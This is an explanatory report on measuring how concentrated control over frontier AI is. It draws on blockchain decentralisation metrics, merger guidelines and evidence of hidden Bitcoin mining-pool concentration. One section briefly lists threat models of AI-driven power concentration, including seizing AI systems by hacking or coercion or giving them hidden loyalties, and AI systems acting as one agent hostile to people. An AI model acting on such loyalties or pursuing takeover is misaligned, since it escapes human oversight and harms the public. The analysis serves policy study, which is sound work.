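# Measuring how concentrated control over frontier AI is

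## What would it mean for control over frontier AI to be concentrated?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Control over frontier AI is the ability to decide whether, how and for whom these models are built, changed, used or switched off. Control is more concentrated when fewer parties have that ability. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have studied this concentration, and their answers differ widely, in large part because they measure different things.

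People who disagree about whether control over AI is concentrated often both have their facts right but are looking at different layers of the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from each of two layers. On a platform that passes requests on to many AI models, a dozen providers shared the traffic in July 2026, and none had as much as a fifth of it. Yet a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, which frontier models need. Someone who knows only about the traffic will call AI an open contest, while someone who knows only about ASML will call it a monopoly.

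### The AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on. The bottom layer is materials and machines. Chipmaking needs refined minerals such as gallium, which comes almost entirely from China as a by-product of processing aluminium ores, and ASML's scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. The next layer is the chips, which take several firms to make. One firm designs the processor, another fabricates it, one of three suppliers provides the fast memory that sits beside it, and a packaging plant joins the parts. Cloud companies then install the chips in data centres, find the electricity to run them, and rent out the computing power.

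Developers use that computing power and large collections of data to train a model. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers that determines how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so the weights count as a separate layer. Some developers publish their weights (open weights), while others guard them closely. The last layer is deployment, meaning the chatbots, programming interfaces and business software that people use to reach a model.

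A law-review article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, traces a request for a joke from ChatGPT down through these layers. ChatGPT is an application that uses a model, GPT-4, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure in turn uses processors designed by Nvidia and fabricated by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. GPT-4 is now an old model, but requests still pass through similar layers. The companies involved have different kinds of control over the request. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, can refuse it immediately, whereas TSMC has already shipped the chips and can only influence how many there will be next year.

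Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. Many of them work in more than one layer of the stack, as when a cloud company also trains models and sells applications, and the money a firm invests in others sometimes flows back to it. Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something the other's AI work needs, and they call the recipient downstream. In their account, this dependence is a source of power, because the few who hold a scarce input can set its price and the terms of access. It also means that when such a supplier fails, the failure spreads to everyone downstream.

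### Who develops, who serves, who owns, who decides

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that few organisations can train a frontier model, that few companies run such models and sell access to them, that few investors own those companies, or that few parties can decide what the models do. Each of these can be true without the others.

Several service providers may sell the same developer's model, so a long list of providers does not prove that there are many developers. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of the routing platform OpenRouter, gives the example of GPT-4o, which customers could get from either OpenAI or Azure; the platform chose between them by price and speed. Open weights widen the gap between the number of providers and the number of developers, since anyone with the necessary hardware can offer the model.

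An organisation can also have some control over an AI company without owning it. In *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024), the think tank Common Wealth argues that large technology companies control AI start-ups by means other than buying them. A corporate investment fund, for instance, can give its parent company early access to a start-up's knowledge and a say in its research direction. A government that holds no shares in a company can go further, by requiring a licence to export a product and then refusing to grant it.

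The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested thinking of AI's coming rise as more or less "concentrated", ranging from one organisation in one country to many organisations and countries. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, found the word too loose because it could refer to three things: development (how few actors build the leading models), service provision (how few host them for others), or control (how few have the power to direct AI systems and decide which tasks they perform). Control in this sense would be about as concentrated as possible if every major system obeyed the US president. It would be widely spread if billions of people each directed their own systems, even if only a few companies had built the models.

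In October 2024, Barnett judged that AI development was becoming concentrated and that service provision probably was too, but that users kept much of the control because they chose what to ask for and how to adapt the models. This bears on the worry that the world's powerful AI systems might come to act as one agent with aims hostile to people. Barnett thought that outcome less likely as long as many users direct the systems toward different goals. That inference holds only if users' instructions outweigh whatever the copies of a single model have in common.

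A reader of the essay objected that the three kinds of concentration are linked, because whoever dominates development or service provision can cut off everyone else, and probably would during very rapid progress. Barnett replied by comparing AI to a rented server. Amazon owns the server and has the final say in a dispute, but it depends on customers' fees and could not use all its servers itself, so it leaves customers largely free to run what they like. Contracts and law could protect users further, just as they prevent a bank from freely spending the money in a customer's account. Barnett conceded that observers might misjudge who has control, since a government able to nationalise AI might turn out to have had it all along.

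The server analogy gives good reason to think a provider won't turn on all its customers at once, because doing so would ruin it. It gives much less reason to rule out smaller moves against them. A provider with a million equal customers loses only a millionth of its revenue by refusing one of them. It can raise prices, and its revenue will rise if customers have nowhere else to go. It can replace a model with a new version that behaves differently, and users who built a business on the old one have to adapt. In all these cases the user still decides what to type, but the provider decides whether the user gets an answer, from which model, and at what price. By the definition of control at the start of this section, both have some control, but the provider's decisions limit the user's.

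How much this matters in practice depends on how easily users can leave. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* describes how today's large internet companies championed open networks while they needed them to reach consumers, then grew more closed once they were dominant and switching had become costly. That happened in another market, though some of the same firms now lead in AI. Further up the supply chain, a supplier has actually cut off access. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals, and in 2024 it barred shipments of both to the United States. Akimitsu reports that gallium then became much more expensive outside China. Barnett's argument from revenue has little force in this case because the supplier was a state, which can bear lost sales that would restrain a company.

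### What people fear, and what each fear requires counting

Concentration is seldom the thing people mind in itself. They mind what a few parties could do with it.

One such thing is exclusion, in which a supplier refuses a customer or a rival, or sets terms that amount to refusal. Economists call it foreclosure when the owner of a bottleneck input uses it to shut out firms downstream. Exclusion is often a greater danger than high prices. Akimitsu points out that a more expensive input raises a product's cost only in proportion to its share of that cost. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would add 0.1% to that cost, but a chip designed around gallium cannot be made without it. The risk of exclusion depends on how many other suppliers a buyer could turn to after a refusal, and how long switching would take. ASML could exclude a buyer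 by itself, whereas twelve interchangeable providers would all have to refuse.

The power to censor has to be counted differently. A provider with 5% of the market can block a topic only for its own users. But if ten providers resell one model that its developer trained to avoid the topic, the restriction affects the customers of all ten. The count should therefore identify the developer whose restrictions other providers inherit, even though that developer's own market share may be small.

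Failures can happen without anyone intending harm. In *SoK*, a survey of how blockchains come to depend on a few parties, Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias (2022) observe that machines from one manufacturer tend to share defects, and that a bug in widely used software can affect everyone who runs it. They define a single point of failure strictly, as one party that could violate a property the system is supposed to have if an adversary controlled it. For accidental failures, the useful measure is the number of shared components, so a hundred independent companies that all rely on the same component count as one case.

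The largest of these fears, and the hardest to measure, is concentrated political power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists several routes to it. A country or laboratory might build up a self-reinforcing lead, or gain a lead suddenly if its AI systems begin to improve themselves. Someone might seize control of existing systems by hacking, by coercion or by giving them hidden loyalties. Or unequal access to hardware might leave others unable to keep up. Shares of public usage would reveal little of this, because they leave out models that a developer keeps for itself and would not change before a seizure. Measuring this risk requires knowing who has the most capable systems and whose orders those systems follow.

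### How blockchains work, and why they are a useful precedent

Researchers who study blockchains met these difficulties earlier. A blockchain is a list of transactions that is copied across many computers, with no bank or other central bookkeeper. *Bitcoin*, published in 2008 under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, set out the design that most people associate with the word. Digital money is easy to copy, so a seller has to be sure that the buyer has not already paid someone else with the same coin, a problem known as double spending. Nakamoto proposed announcing every transaction publicly and having the network agree on a single order for the transactions.

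Computers called miners gather new transactions into blocks. Each miner races to solve a puzzle whose answer takes a vast number of guesses to find and one calculation to check. The winner adds its block to the chain and receives new coins. Every block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old block must solve its puzzle again, along with the puzzles of all later blocks. If two versions of the chain compete, the computers accept the longer one, which took more work to produce. Influence therefore depends on computing power, and registering under many names doesn't increase it.

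This is also the weak point, because an attacker who wants to undo a payment can secretly start a rival chain from just before the payment and publish it once it is longer. If *p* is the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* is the probability that the attacker does, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind has a (*q*/*p*)^*z* chance of ever catching up when *q* is smaller than *p*, and a chance of 1 otherwise. Nakamoto then calculated the risk for a seller who waits for some blocks before handing over the goods, allowing for the attacker's secret progress. After five blocks, an attacker with 10 per cent of the mining power succeeds less than once in a thousand tries, and one with 30 per cent succeeds about 18 times in a hundred. If the attacker has 45 per cent, the seller has to wait 340 blocks to bring the risk under one in a thousand, and no wait is long enough if the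 attacker has half or more.

Even then, the attacker cannot forge coins or spend other people's, because the other computers reject invalid transactions. The attacker can reverse their own recent payments and, as Ovezik and colleagues add, keep other people's transactions off the ledger. "Control of the blockchain" therefore means the ability to take a few specific actions, each of which requires a certain share of some resource.

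The required share varies with the design. Ethereum and many other blockchains rely on validators instead of miners. Validators deposit coins as a stake and have a say in proportion to it. In most such systems, malicious validators can halt the network with a third of the stake, according to *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* (Sultanik, Remie and colleagues, 2022).

Two later developments gave people other than the resource owners influence over the ledger. A small miner wins a block very rarely, so most join a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' computing power and shares out the income. The pool's leader usually chooses which transactions go into a block, and the members often do not check them. All participants also run a client, the program that connects a computer to the network and applies its rules. Ethereum has several clients, written by separate teams, and *Client diversity*,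 a page of its documentation, explains why none should dominate. A bug in a client that runs on more than a third of the computers could keep the network from making transactions final. With two thirds, the network could settle on a wrong version of the ledger. The team that wrote the client need not own any coins or mining machines for this to happen.

Blockchains are a good precedent partly because dispersed control was their selling point. Sultanik and colleagues, in a report for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, wrote that the attraction was secure operation "without any centralized control". That gave critics a specific claim to test. Supporters pointed to open entry and to participants all over the world, while critics pointed to the few parties who maintained the system or held most of the wealth. Ovezik and colleagues think both sides could be right, each about different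 layers. They also warn against treating decentralisation as a goal in itself, since a centralised system can be safer against some threats.

The other reason is that outsiders can check. In August 2025 Qubic, a separate blockchain network, directed its miners to the cryptocurrency Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Monero's blocks are hard to attribute because they hide who receives a payment and do not name the pool that made them. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, still identified Qubic's blocks by combining the chain with messages from Qubic's pool, records kept by Monero users, and keys that Qubic published after each week, which showed which rewards had been its own. Qubic's share averaged about 23 per cent over the period. It passed one half in a few single hours but never reached 51 per cent over a full day or week.

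AI has no ledger of this kind. Cen and colleagues had to assemble their network from news articles, press releases and company blogs, and it omits private deals.

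## How do concentration measures work, and why do they disagree?

Even a complete public ledger only lists the parties and what each one holds. A concentration measure turns that list into a number, and common measures can rank the same two markets in opposite orders.

Suppose that in market A, one party holds 51% of the resource and 49 others hold 1% each, while in market B, ten parties hold 10% each. Anyone who fears a takeover should prefer B, because no single party there can outvote the rest, but someone who wants many suppliers to choose from might prefer A. Let n be the number of parties in a market and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ their shares, from largest to smallest.

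### Counting from the top

The concentration ratio is the combined share of the k largest parties:

CRₖ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

Economists usually set k at three, four or five. With k at four, the ratio is 54% in A and 40% in B, so A is more concentrated. With k at ten, it is 60% in A and 100% in B, so B is more concentrated. The ranking changes between k at five and k at six, and the formula provides no basis for choosing one over the other.

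The Nakamoto coefficient fixes the share instead and counts the parties. It is the smallest k for which

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > 50%

A has a coefficient of 1. B has 6, because five of its parties hold exactly half, which is not a majority.

Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee proposed the Nakamoto coefficient in 2017 and named it after Bitcoin's inventor. They had started from the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, but it does not show how many parties an attacker would have to compromise. In *Quantifying Decentralization*, they imagine a blockchain with 1,000 exchanges and ten miners. The exchanges are more unequal, with a Gini of 0.8 against 0.7 for the miners. Yet the miners are the weak point, because an attacker might need to compromise only three of them, compared with 57 exchanges.

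Srinivasan and Lee then calculated the coefficient for six parts of Bitcoin and Ethereum (mining, client software, developers, exchanges, the location of computers, and coin ownership) and used the lowest value as the figure for each whole system. It was 1 for both, since most computers on each network ran a single program. They accepted that the result depends on which parts an analyst considers essential. Counting a founder and spokesman as a part would be enough to give Ethereum a score of 1, and counting countries would have given Bitcoin the same score at the time because China had most of the mining.

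Not every action needs a majority. The threshold index replaces one half with whatever share τ the action requires:

the smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ > τ

With τ at one third, the index is 1 in A and 4 in B. With τ at two thirds, it is 17 in A and 7 in B. A proposal that needs more than two thirds of the votes therefore requires a much wider coalition in A, although A's largest holder can block it alone. Measuring the power to act requires a different threshold from measuring the power to block, and an analyst who reports only one can make either market look safer. Legislation sometimes sets the threshold. For example, a US bill would have treated a blockchain's coin as a security if any single party controlled more than 20% of the supply.

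Harding replied in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure* that counting majorities leaves out minorities who are willing to pay for an attack. By Nakamoto's own calculations, a miner with less than half the computing power can still reverse a payment if it accepts the cost and the risk of failure. Harding also pointed out that most of the inputs are self-reported. Miners choose whether to sign their blocks, and exchanges have published false trading volumes. Harding did not accept that a single dominant program is a weakness, since several versions of the same rules give reviewers more work and create more chances for a bug to split the network. Ethereum's developers take the opposite view. The coefficient cannot settle that disagreement, because whoever calculates it must first decide which parts matter.

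### Counting everyone

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) takes in every party but gives the large ones extra weight by squaring the shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With shares in percentages, A has an HHI of 51² + 49 × 1² = 2,650 and B has 10 × 10² = 1,000. A's small holders together have nearly half the resource but contribute only 49 of A's 2,650 points. Two economists developed the index independently, according to the competition policy publication ProMarket (2024). Albert Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study trade patterns, and Orris Herfindahl applied it to the American steel industry in a 1950 doctoral thesis.

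An HHI is easier to read as an effective number, the number of equal-sized parties that would produce it:

effective number = 10,000 / HHI

A's 50 parties are as concentrated as 3.8 equal ones. B's ten parties are equal already, so its effective number is 10.

The Gini coefficient compares every party with every other. If xᵢ is what party i holds and m is the average holding, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²m)

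where the sum counts each pair in both directions. The result is 0.49 for A and 0 for B. Equality is a different thing from dispersion, however. As Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, point out, a market with a single party also has a Gini of 0, since there is nobody for that party to be unequal to.

The Gini also depends on who is counted. If we add 40 parties that hold nothing to B's ten, B's Gini jumps from 0 to 0.8, well above A's, while the HHI, the Nakamoto coefficient and the entropy don't change. Srinivasan and Lee ran into this problem when measuring Bitcoin ownership. The Gini came out above 0.99 whether they included everyone on Earth or only the addresses with a balance, so they restricted it to addresses worth more than $500,000, a cut-off they called imperfect.

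Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess who holds a randomly chosen unit of the resource. With shares as fractions of one,

H = −(s₁ log₂ s₁ + s₂ log₂ s₂ + … + sₙ log₂ sₙ)

Entropy is measured in bits, and a bit is roughly one well-chosen yes-or-no question. B's entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and A's is about 3.75. In A, asking whether it is the big holder identifies the holder about half the time, but otherwise leaves 49 candidates. By entropy, A is the more dispersed market, even though one party in it holds a majority.

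| Measure | Market A | Market B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-party concentration ratio | 54% | 40% | A |
| Ten-party concentration ratio | 60% | 100% | B |
| HHI | 2,650 | 1,000 | A |
| Effective number | 3.8 | 10 | A |
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0 | A |
| Shannon entropy | 3.75 bits | 3.32 bits | B |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 1 | 6 | A |
| Threshold index, one third | 1 | 4 | A |
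| Threshold index, two thirds | 17 | 7 | B |

### How much should small holders count?

Much of the conflict between entropy and the HHI comes down to the weight of small holders. Both belong to a family called Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable setting α:

H_α = log₂(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₙ^α) / (1 − α)

Raising 2 to the power H_α gives an effective number of parties for any α. At α = 0, every party counts equally, however little it holds, and A has 50. As α approaches 1, H_α approaches Shannon entropy, and A has about 13.5. At α = 2, the result is the HHI's effective number, and A has 3.8. For very large α, only the biggest holder matters, and A has about 2. B has 10 at every α. The ranking of the two markets reverses at an α of about 1.16, so A is less concentrated than B by Shannon entropy but more concentrated by the HHI.

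Ju and colleagues recommend Shannon entropy as the general measure. They consider a system more decentralised if it has more parties and if control is more evenly spread among them, and entropy responds to both. They find the HHI awkward for very dispersed systems. Going from 10,000 equal parties to 20,000 lowers the HHI from 1 to 0.5 on a scale of 10,000, while entropy rises by one bit. They also object that the Nakamoto coefficient contains no information about anyone outside the smallest majority.

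Their two criteria conflict for A and B, though, because A has more parties and B has the more even spread. A happens to have the higher entropy, so by that measure it is less concentrated. Ovezik and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, since a blockchain with a majority holder can have arbitrarily high entropy if enough small participants join. If A's 49 small holders became 49,000, sharing the same 49%, the entropy would rise to about 8.6 bits, as much as nearly 400 equal parties would produce, yet the majority holder could still do everything it could before. The HHI would fall only slightly, from 2,650 to just over 2,601.

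The two teams disagree less than this suggests, because Ju and colleagues accept the Nakamoto coefficient for block production, where a majority can take over. The objection to entropy is decisive when the danger is a takeover of that kind. Entropy is better suited to questions about variety, such as how many different sources a population draws on.

### The choices that come before the formula

All these formulas need a list of shares, and compiling one takes judgement. In a second survey, *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (2025), Ovezik and colleagues break the work into steps. The analyst picks a resource, such as blocks produced or coins owned, and groups the names that belong to one party. The analyst then chooses a time window for estimating the shares, decides who was active in that period, and may set a threshold that excludes the smallest holders. The last step before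 applying a metric is to decide how often to repeat the measurement. The team compared how 20 earlier studies handled these steps and tested the choices on data from the Bitcoin, Cardano, Ethereum, Litecoin and Tezos blockchains.

Fourteen of the 20 studies did no clustering, counting those that don't mention it. Suppose six of B's ten parties have the same owner. Grouping them raises B's HHI from 1,000 to 4,000 and lowers its Nakamoto coefficient from 6 to 1, though the recorded holdings stay the same. Analysts can find some of these links in the ledger, since addresses that pay jointly in one transaction probably have one owner. Other links come from public labels and company records. Analysts must also decide what counts as a party, because a mining pool could be one party or thousands. When Ovezik and colleagues grouped Bitcoin addresses by public labels, the HHI of coin ownership was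 higher than the ungrouped figure from 2016 onward. It might have been higher before then too, but few labels exist for the early years.

Clustering can move the Gini and the HHI in opposite directions. If A's 49 small holders are actually a single company, the market has two parties, with 51% and 49%. The HHI almost doubles, to 5,002, while the Gini falls from 0.49 to 0.01. Readers could mistake the lower Gini for lower concentration, although control is more concentrated than it first appeared.

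The time window matters when nobody can observe the resource directly. Outsiders cannot see a miner's computing power, so they estimate it from the fraction of recent blocks the miner produced. Over a short window, the estimate mostly reflects luck, as in the few one-hour windows when Qubic produced more than half of Monero's blocks. Ovezik and colleagues recommend a window of at least a week for Bitcoin and warn against windows of fewer than 150 blocks, or about a day. Five of the 15 studies of block production had used windows that short.

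A miner who finds no block in a given week may still have been mining, and leaving such miners out makes mining look more equal. Bitcoin's weekly Gini differed greatly depending on whether the team counted only that week's successful miners or everyone who had produced a block between 2018 and 2024. None of the earlier studies had treated the choice of whom to count as a separate decision. The team suggests counting miners over a period about twice as long as the one used to measure their shares, though its own analysis counted miners from the whole period and so must have included some who had long since quit.

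Changing which holders are counted can reverse the trend in a concentration measure. Ovezik and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient of Bitcoin ownership month by month under several cut-offs. They compared the resulting trends using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two series rank the months in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The correlation between the series for the 1,000 richest holders and the series for all holders was −0.93. As ownership became more equal among the top 1,000, it generally became less equal among all holders. Both series can be accurate because they describe different groups. For example, a wave of newcomers with tiny balances raises inequality among all holders without affecting the top 1,000. But an analyst who is free to set the cut-off can use it to get either trend. Excluding only holders too poor to pay a transaction fee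 gave practically the same trend as including everyone.

The team also asked whether the metrics capture one thing or several. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind a set of correlated measurements. They applied it to the number of parties and six of the measures already described, all calculated for block production. They included Ethereum twice because it replaced its miners (proof of work) with validators (proof of stake) in September 2022.

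In the three proof-of-work systems, having more participants did not mean that control was more widely spread. Bitcoin's HHI and Nakamoto coefficient were strongly correlated with each other (0.93 in absolute value), but neither had any real correlation with the number of miners or pools. Ovezik and colleagues suggest economies of scale as a possible reason, since large operations mine more cheaply.

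In the three proof-of-stake systems, all the metrics fell under one factor. That contrast rests on only six cases and is not clear-cut. The number of parties rose and fell with the other measures in Cardano, but in Tezos its correlation with the HHI was −0.08. For coin ownership, the team found no consistent pattern. The result is a good reason not to use the number of parties as a measure of control, but it is weaker evidence that one design turns participation into dispersed power better than the other.

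### Does a high figure mean power?

Competition authorities have used the HHI for decades and attach legal consequences to it. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, issued by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, treats a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800 points, which corresponds to about five and a half equal firms. A merger is presumed illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or leaves the merged firm with more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption.

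Under the 2010 guidelines, as the Department of Justice summarised them at the time, the threshold was 2,500 (four equal firms) and the increase had to exceed 200. The lower threshold of 1,800 is older, as the agencies also used it from 1982 until 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the guidelines set out enforcement policy and do not bind courts. According to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025), the agencies confirmed on 18 February 2025 that they would keep the 2023 guidelines, which some observers had expected the Trump administration to drop.

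A merger of parties with shares a and b raises the HHI by 2ab points. If A's largest holder buys one of the small ones, the HHI rises by 2 × 51 × 1 = 102, which is just enough for the presumption under the 2023 rules but well short of enough under the 2010 rules. If two of B's parties merge, the HHI rises by 200, but no presumption applies because it only reaches 1,200. Nocke and Whinston argue on theoretical and empirical grounds that agencies screening a merger for harm to consumers should consider only the change in HHI, not its level. By that standard, the merger in B deserves more scrutiny than the one in A.

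Screening a merger is a narrower task than judging how much power a firm already has. Economists define market power as a firm's ability to influence the price at which it sells, and measure it by the gap between that price and the cost of one more unit. Syverson (2019) explains in *Macroeconomics and Market Power* why concentration is a poor substitute for this measure. Concentration results from competition, costs and demand, so it is not an independent cause of how competitive a market is. Higher concentration can accompany either less competition or more, and we generally cannot tell which from concentration alone.

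In one standard model the barometer works. Antoine Cournot's model describes firms that sell an identical product and compete by choosing how much to make. Let the elasticity of demand, ε, be the percentage by which total sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Each firm chooses its most profitable output, and its margin, as a fraction of the price, comes to its market share divided by ε. Averaging the margins, with each firm weighted by its share, gives

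average margin = HHI / ε

with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 2, the average margin is about 13% in A and 5% in B.

Syverson's counterexample simplifies a model by Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano. Firms have different costs and sell different varieties of a product, and γ measures how reluctant customers are to switch between varieties. Firms with costs above a certain cut-off cannot survive, and the average margin is a quarter of that cut-off. The cut-off varies with the cube root of γ, so if γ falls to an eighth of its value, customers switch more readily and both the cut-off and the average margin halve. The highest-cost firms close, and the lowest-cost firms take a larger share of sales. Concentration rises because competition has become fiercer. The survivors' average profits also rise, so high profits do not prove a lack of competition either.

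Because of this ambiguity, economists have turned to markups as a clearer sign of power, as Basu (2019) describes in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?*. In *Do Increasing Markups Matter?*, Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton (2019) call the older practice of inferring an industry's conduct and performance from its structure "discredited" and ask for careful studies of individual industries. Miller, Berry and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* that demand and supply determine both the price and the HHI, so a correlation between the two does not show what a merger would do. They object to using that correlation to prove harm, but still consider the legal presumption against mergers in concentrated markets consistent with economic theory.

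Concentration measures also depend on how the market is defined. Syverson cites Carl Shapiro's criticism that many studies of rising concentration in the United States defined industries too broadly and used national figures for local markets. A restaurant chain that opens branches in many towns raises national concentration while adding a competitor in each town. National figures can also understate concentration. If B's ten parties each serve a different region, and the regions cannot trade with one another, the HHI is 1,000 for the country but 10,000 in every region. Defining a market too narrowly has the opposite effect. If A's customers could just as easily buy from a neighbouring market three times its size, the 51% holder has less than 13% of the combined market.

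A concentration figure is still informative about power where buyers have few substitutes and the analyst has drawn the market's boundary around the alternatives they actually have. In Cournot's formula, the HHI has a larger effect on the average margin when ε is smaller, and ε is smaller when buyers have fewer substitutes. With ε at 0.3, even the evenly divided market B has an average margin of 33%, compared with 13% for market A with ε at 2.

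Control is also broader than the ability to set prices. A supplier can refuse to sell, and the effect depends on how much more the others can produce. If the largest holder in A stopped supplying, the other 49 would have to slightly more than double their output to make up the loss. If one of B's ten stopped, the remaining nine would each need to produce about 11% more. Whether they could do so, and how soon, depends on their spare capacity, which market shares don't measure.

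## What hidden concentration did researchers find in blockchains?

Bitcoin's ledger usually shows which mining pool produced a block, because pools add a short text tag to their blocks. According to these tags, AntPool, which belongs to the mining-machine maker Bitmain, produced 24.8% of blocks in the month to mid-September 2024, competing with more than a dozen other pools. But a pool can also act as a proxy, recruiting and paying miners to work on blocks whose contents another pool chose. The proxy puts its own tag on those blocks, so the ledger alone does not show the other pool's role.

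### Pools that send out the same work

0xB10C, a pseudonymous developer who runs monitoring tools for Bitcoin, looked for signs of proxy pools in the instructions that pools send their miners (*Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools*, 2024).

A pool draws up a block template, an ordered list of the transactions it wants in the next block. Miners can work on the puzzle without seeing the list because they need only a single fingerprint of the whole block. A computer gets this by fingerprinting the transactions in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one is left. So each job a pool sends contains only a dozen or so intermediate fingerprints. The first covers one transaction, the second two, the third four, and the twelfth up to 2,048. If two pools send the same fingerprint in the same position, they have chosen the same transactions, in the same order, for that part of the block.

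0xB10C gave later positions more weight because they cover more transactions. If *l* is the length of the shorter list of fingerprints, then

similarity = sum of (1/2)^(1 + *l* − *i*) over every position *i* where the two lists match

Two pools that match in the first seven of ten positions score only about 12.5%, because the last three positions cover most of the block. The score can miss a shared template, since a small change in transaction order alters the fingerprints.

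The data were 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations, collected between 1 June and 12 September 2024. 0xB10C compared the latest jobs every five minutes. To get a baseline for independent pools, 0xB10C compared CKPool's template with one of those from the pool Ocean. Both templates probably came from unmodified copies of Bitcoin Core, the program most Bitcoin computers run. They usually agreed on the first transaction but never on the last positions, and scored 1%. AntPool and Poolin scored 99%, and AntPool and BTC.com scored 98%.

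How much this adds to AntPool's share depends on how similar two templates must be to count as the same. The stricter grouping of AntPool, BTC.com and Poolin produced 26.0% of blocks, barely more than AntPool alone. 0xB10C also grouped nine pools by a looser standard, which included partial matches, such as the 32% match between AntPool and Braiins, and pools that had forwarded another pool's jobs for a time. These nine produced 37.6% of blocks, more than the 31.3% produced by Foundry, the largest pool when blocks are attributed by their tags.

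Shared mistakes provided a second kind of evidence. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025), by 0xB10C, followed up an observation by another developer, boerst. On 6 December 2024, AntPool, Braiins, Poolin, Binance Pool and Ultimus all sent out jobs that claimed about 3.28 bitcoin for the pool when the rules allowed 3.125, so any block built from them would have been invalid. The amounts were left over from each pool's previous job, and the error appeared when one of AntPool's blocks was competing with a rival's. Some or all of the five pools repeated it twice that month and again on 1 March 2025, when their miners spent about 35 seconds on an invalid block. Independent pools may agree on which transactions pay best, but they are unlikely to make the same accounting error at the same moment.

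In 2024, 0xB10C wrote that nobody had proved the nine pools had one owner, but after the invalid jobs, 0xB10C concluded that a single entity operated the pools involved. The errors don't prove that, since a customer that forwards a supplier's jobs also forwards its mistakes. Whether the pools share an operator or only a supplier makes no difference to the risk of censorship, because whoever builds the template decides which transactions go in. It does affect how long the arrangement might last, because a customer can change suppliers. Binance Pool appears to have done so on 23 August 2024, when its templates stopped matching SpiderPool's and began to match AntPool's.

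*Who Sets Bitcoin's Mempool Policy?* (Kumar, 2026) found mixed evidence. Kumar worked out when 22 pools began to mine newly permitted kinds of transaction between June 2024 and November 2026. The eight pools with templates like AntPool's copied its fee settings within days but did not follow its software upgrades. Seven of them never adopted any of four changes that made it safer to close channels on Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin. If these pools were forwarding AntPool's current jobs, their blocks should have changed when AntPool's did. Perhaps AntPool sent them jobs from older servers, or they ran their own computers with settings it gave them.

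In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, published that April, 0xB10C no longer included SpiderPool in the assumed group, for lack of evidence, but had added several small pools. With the group counted as one pool, six pools mined more than 95% of blocks, compared with less than 65% for the six largest in May 2017, when mining was most dispersed. 0xB10C estimated the group's share at about 40% in 2023 and the first half of 2024. An attacker with that much mining power has roughly an even chance of outpacing everyone else over six blocks.

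The correction still matters in 2026. The table below uses mid-May shares from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. The middle column groups AntPool with six other listed pools (SecPool, Luxor, Braiins, Binance Pool, Ultimus and Poolin), following the *AntPool & Friends* page on 0xB10C's data site, mainnet.observer. The last column adds SpiderPool to that group.

| | By tag | AntPool's group as one pool | Group including SpiderPool |
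|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| AntPool or its group | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| HHI | 1,640 | 2,020 | 2,600 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Grouping takes the HHI past the US merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800 and lowers the Nakamoto coefficient from 3 to 2. By contrast, D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, which counts by tag, gave an HHI of 1,491 over a month in mid-2026 and labelled mining "unconcentrated". The table's figures are rough. Poolin's share of 0.23% is one block in about 440, so the shares cover only about three days, less than the week Ovezik and colleagues recommend. The decision about SpiderPool also changes the HHI more than grouping the other six does.

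### Hosts and networks

The pools rely on companies to carry their messages. Sultanik and colleagues reported to DARPA in 2022 that Bitcoin had an estimated 59,000 nodes, the computers that keep copies of the ledger and pass on transactions. But the four largest pools had a majority of the mining power, and each reached the network through a gateway node. An attacker who took over those four gateways could at least cut that mining power off from the network.

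Sultanik and colleagues also reported that three internet providers carried 60% of Bitcoin's traffic. The figure came from a 2017 paper on routing attacks and was already old in 2022. The traffic was unencrypted, so a provider could read messages and choose which to drop.

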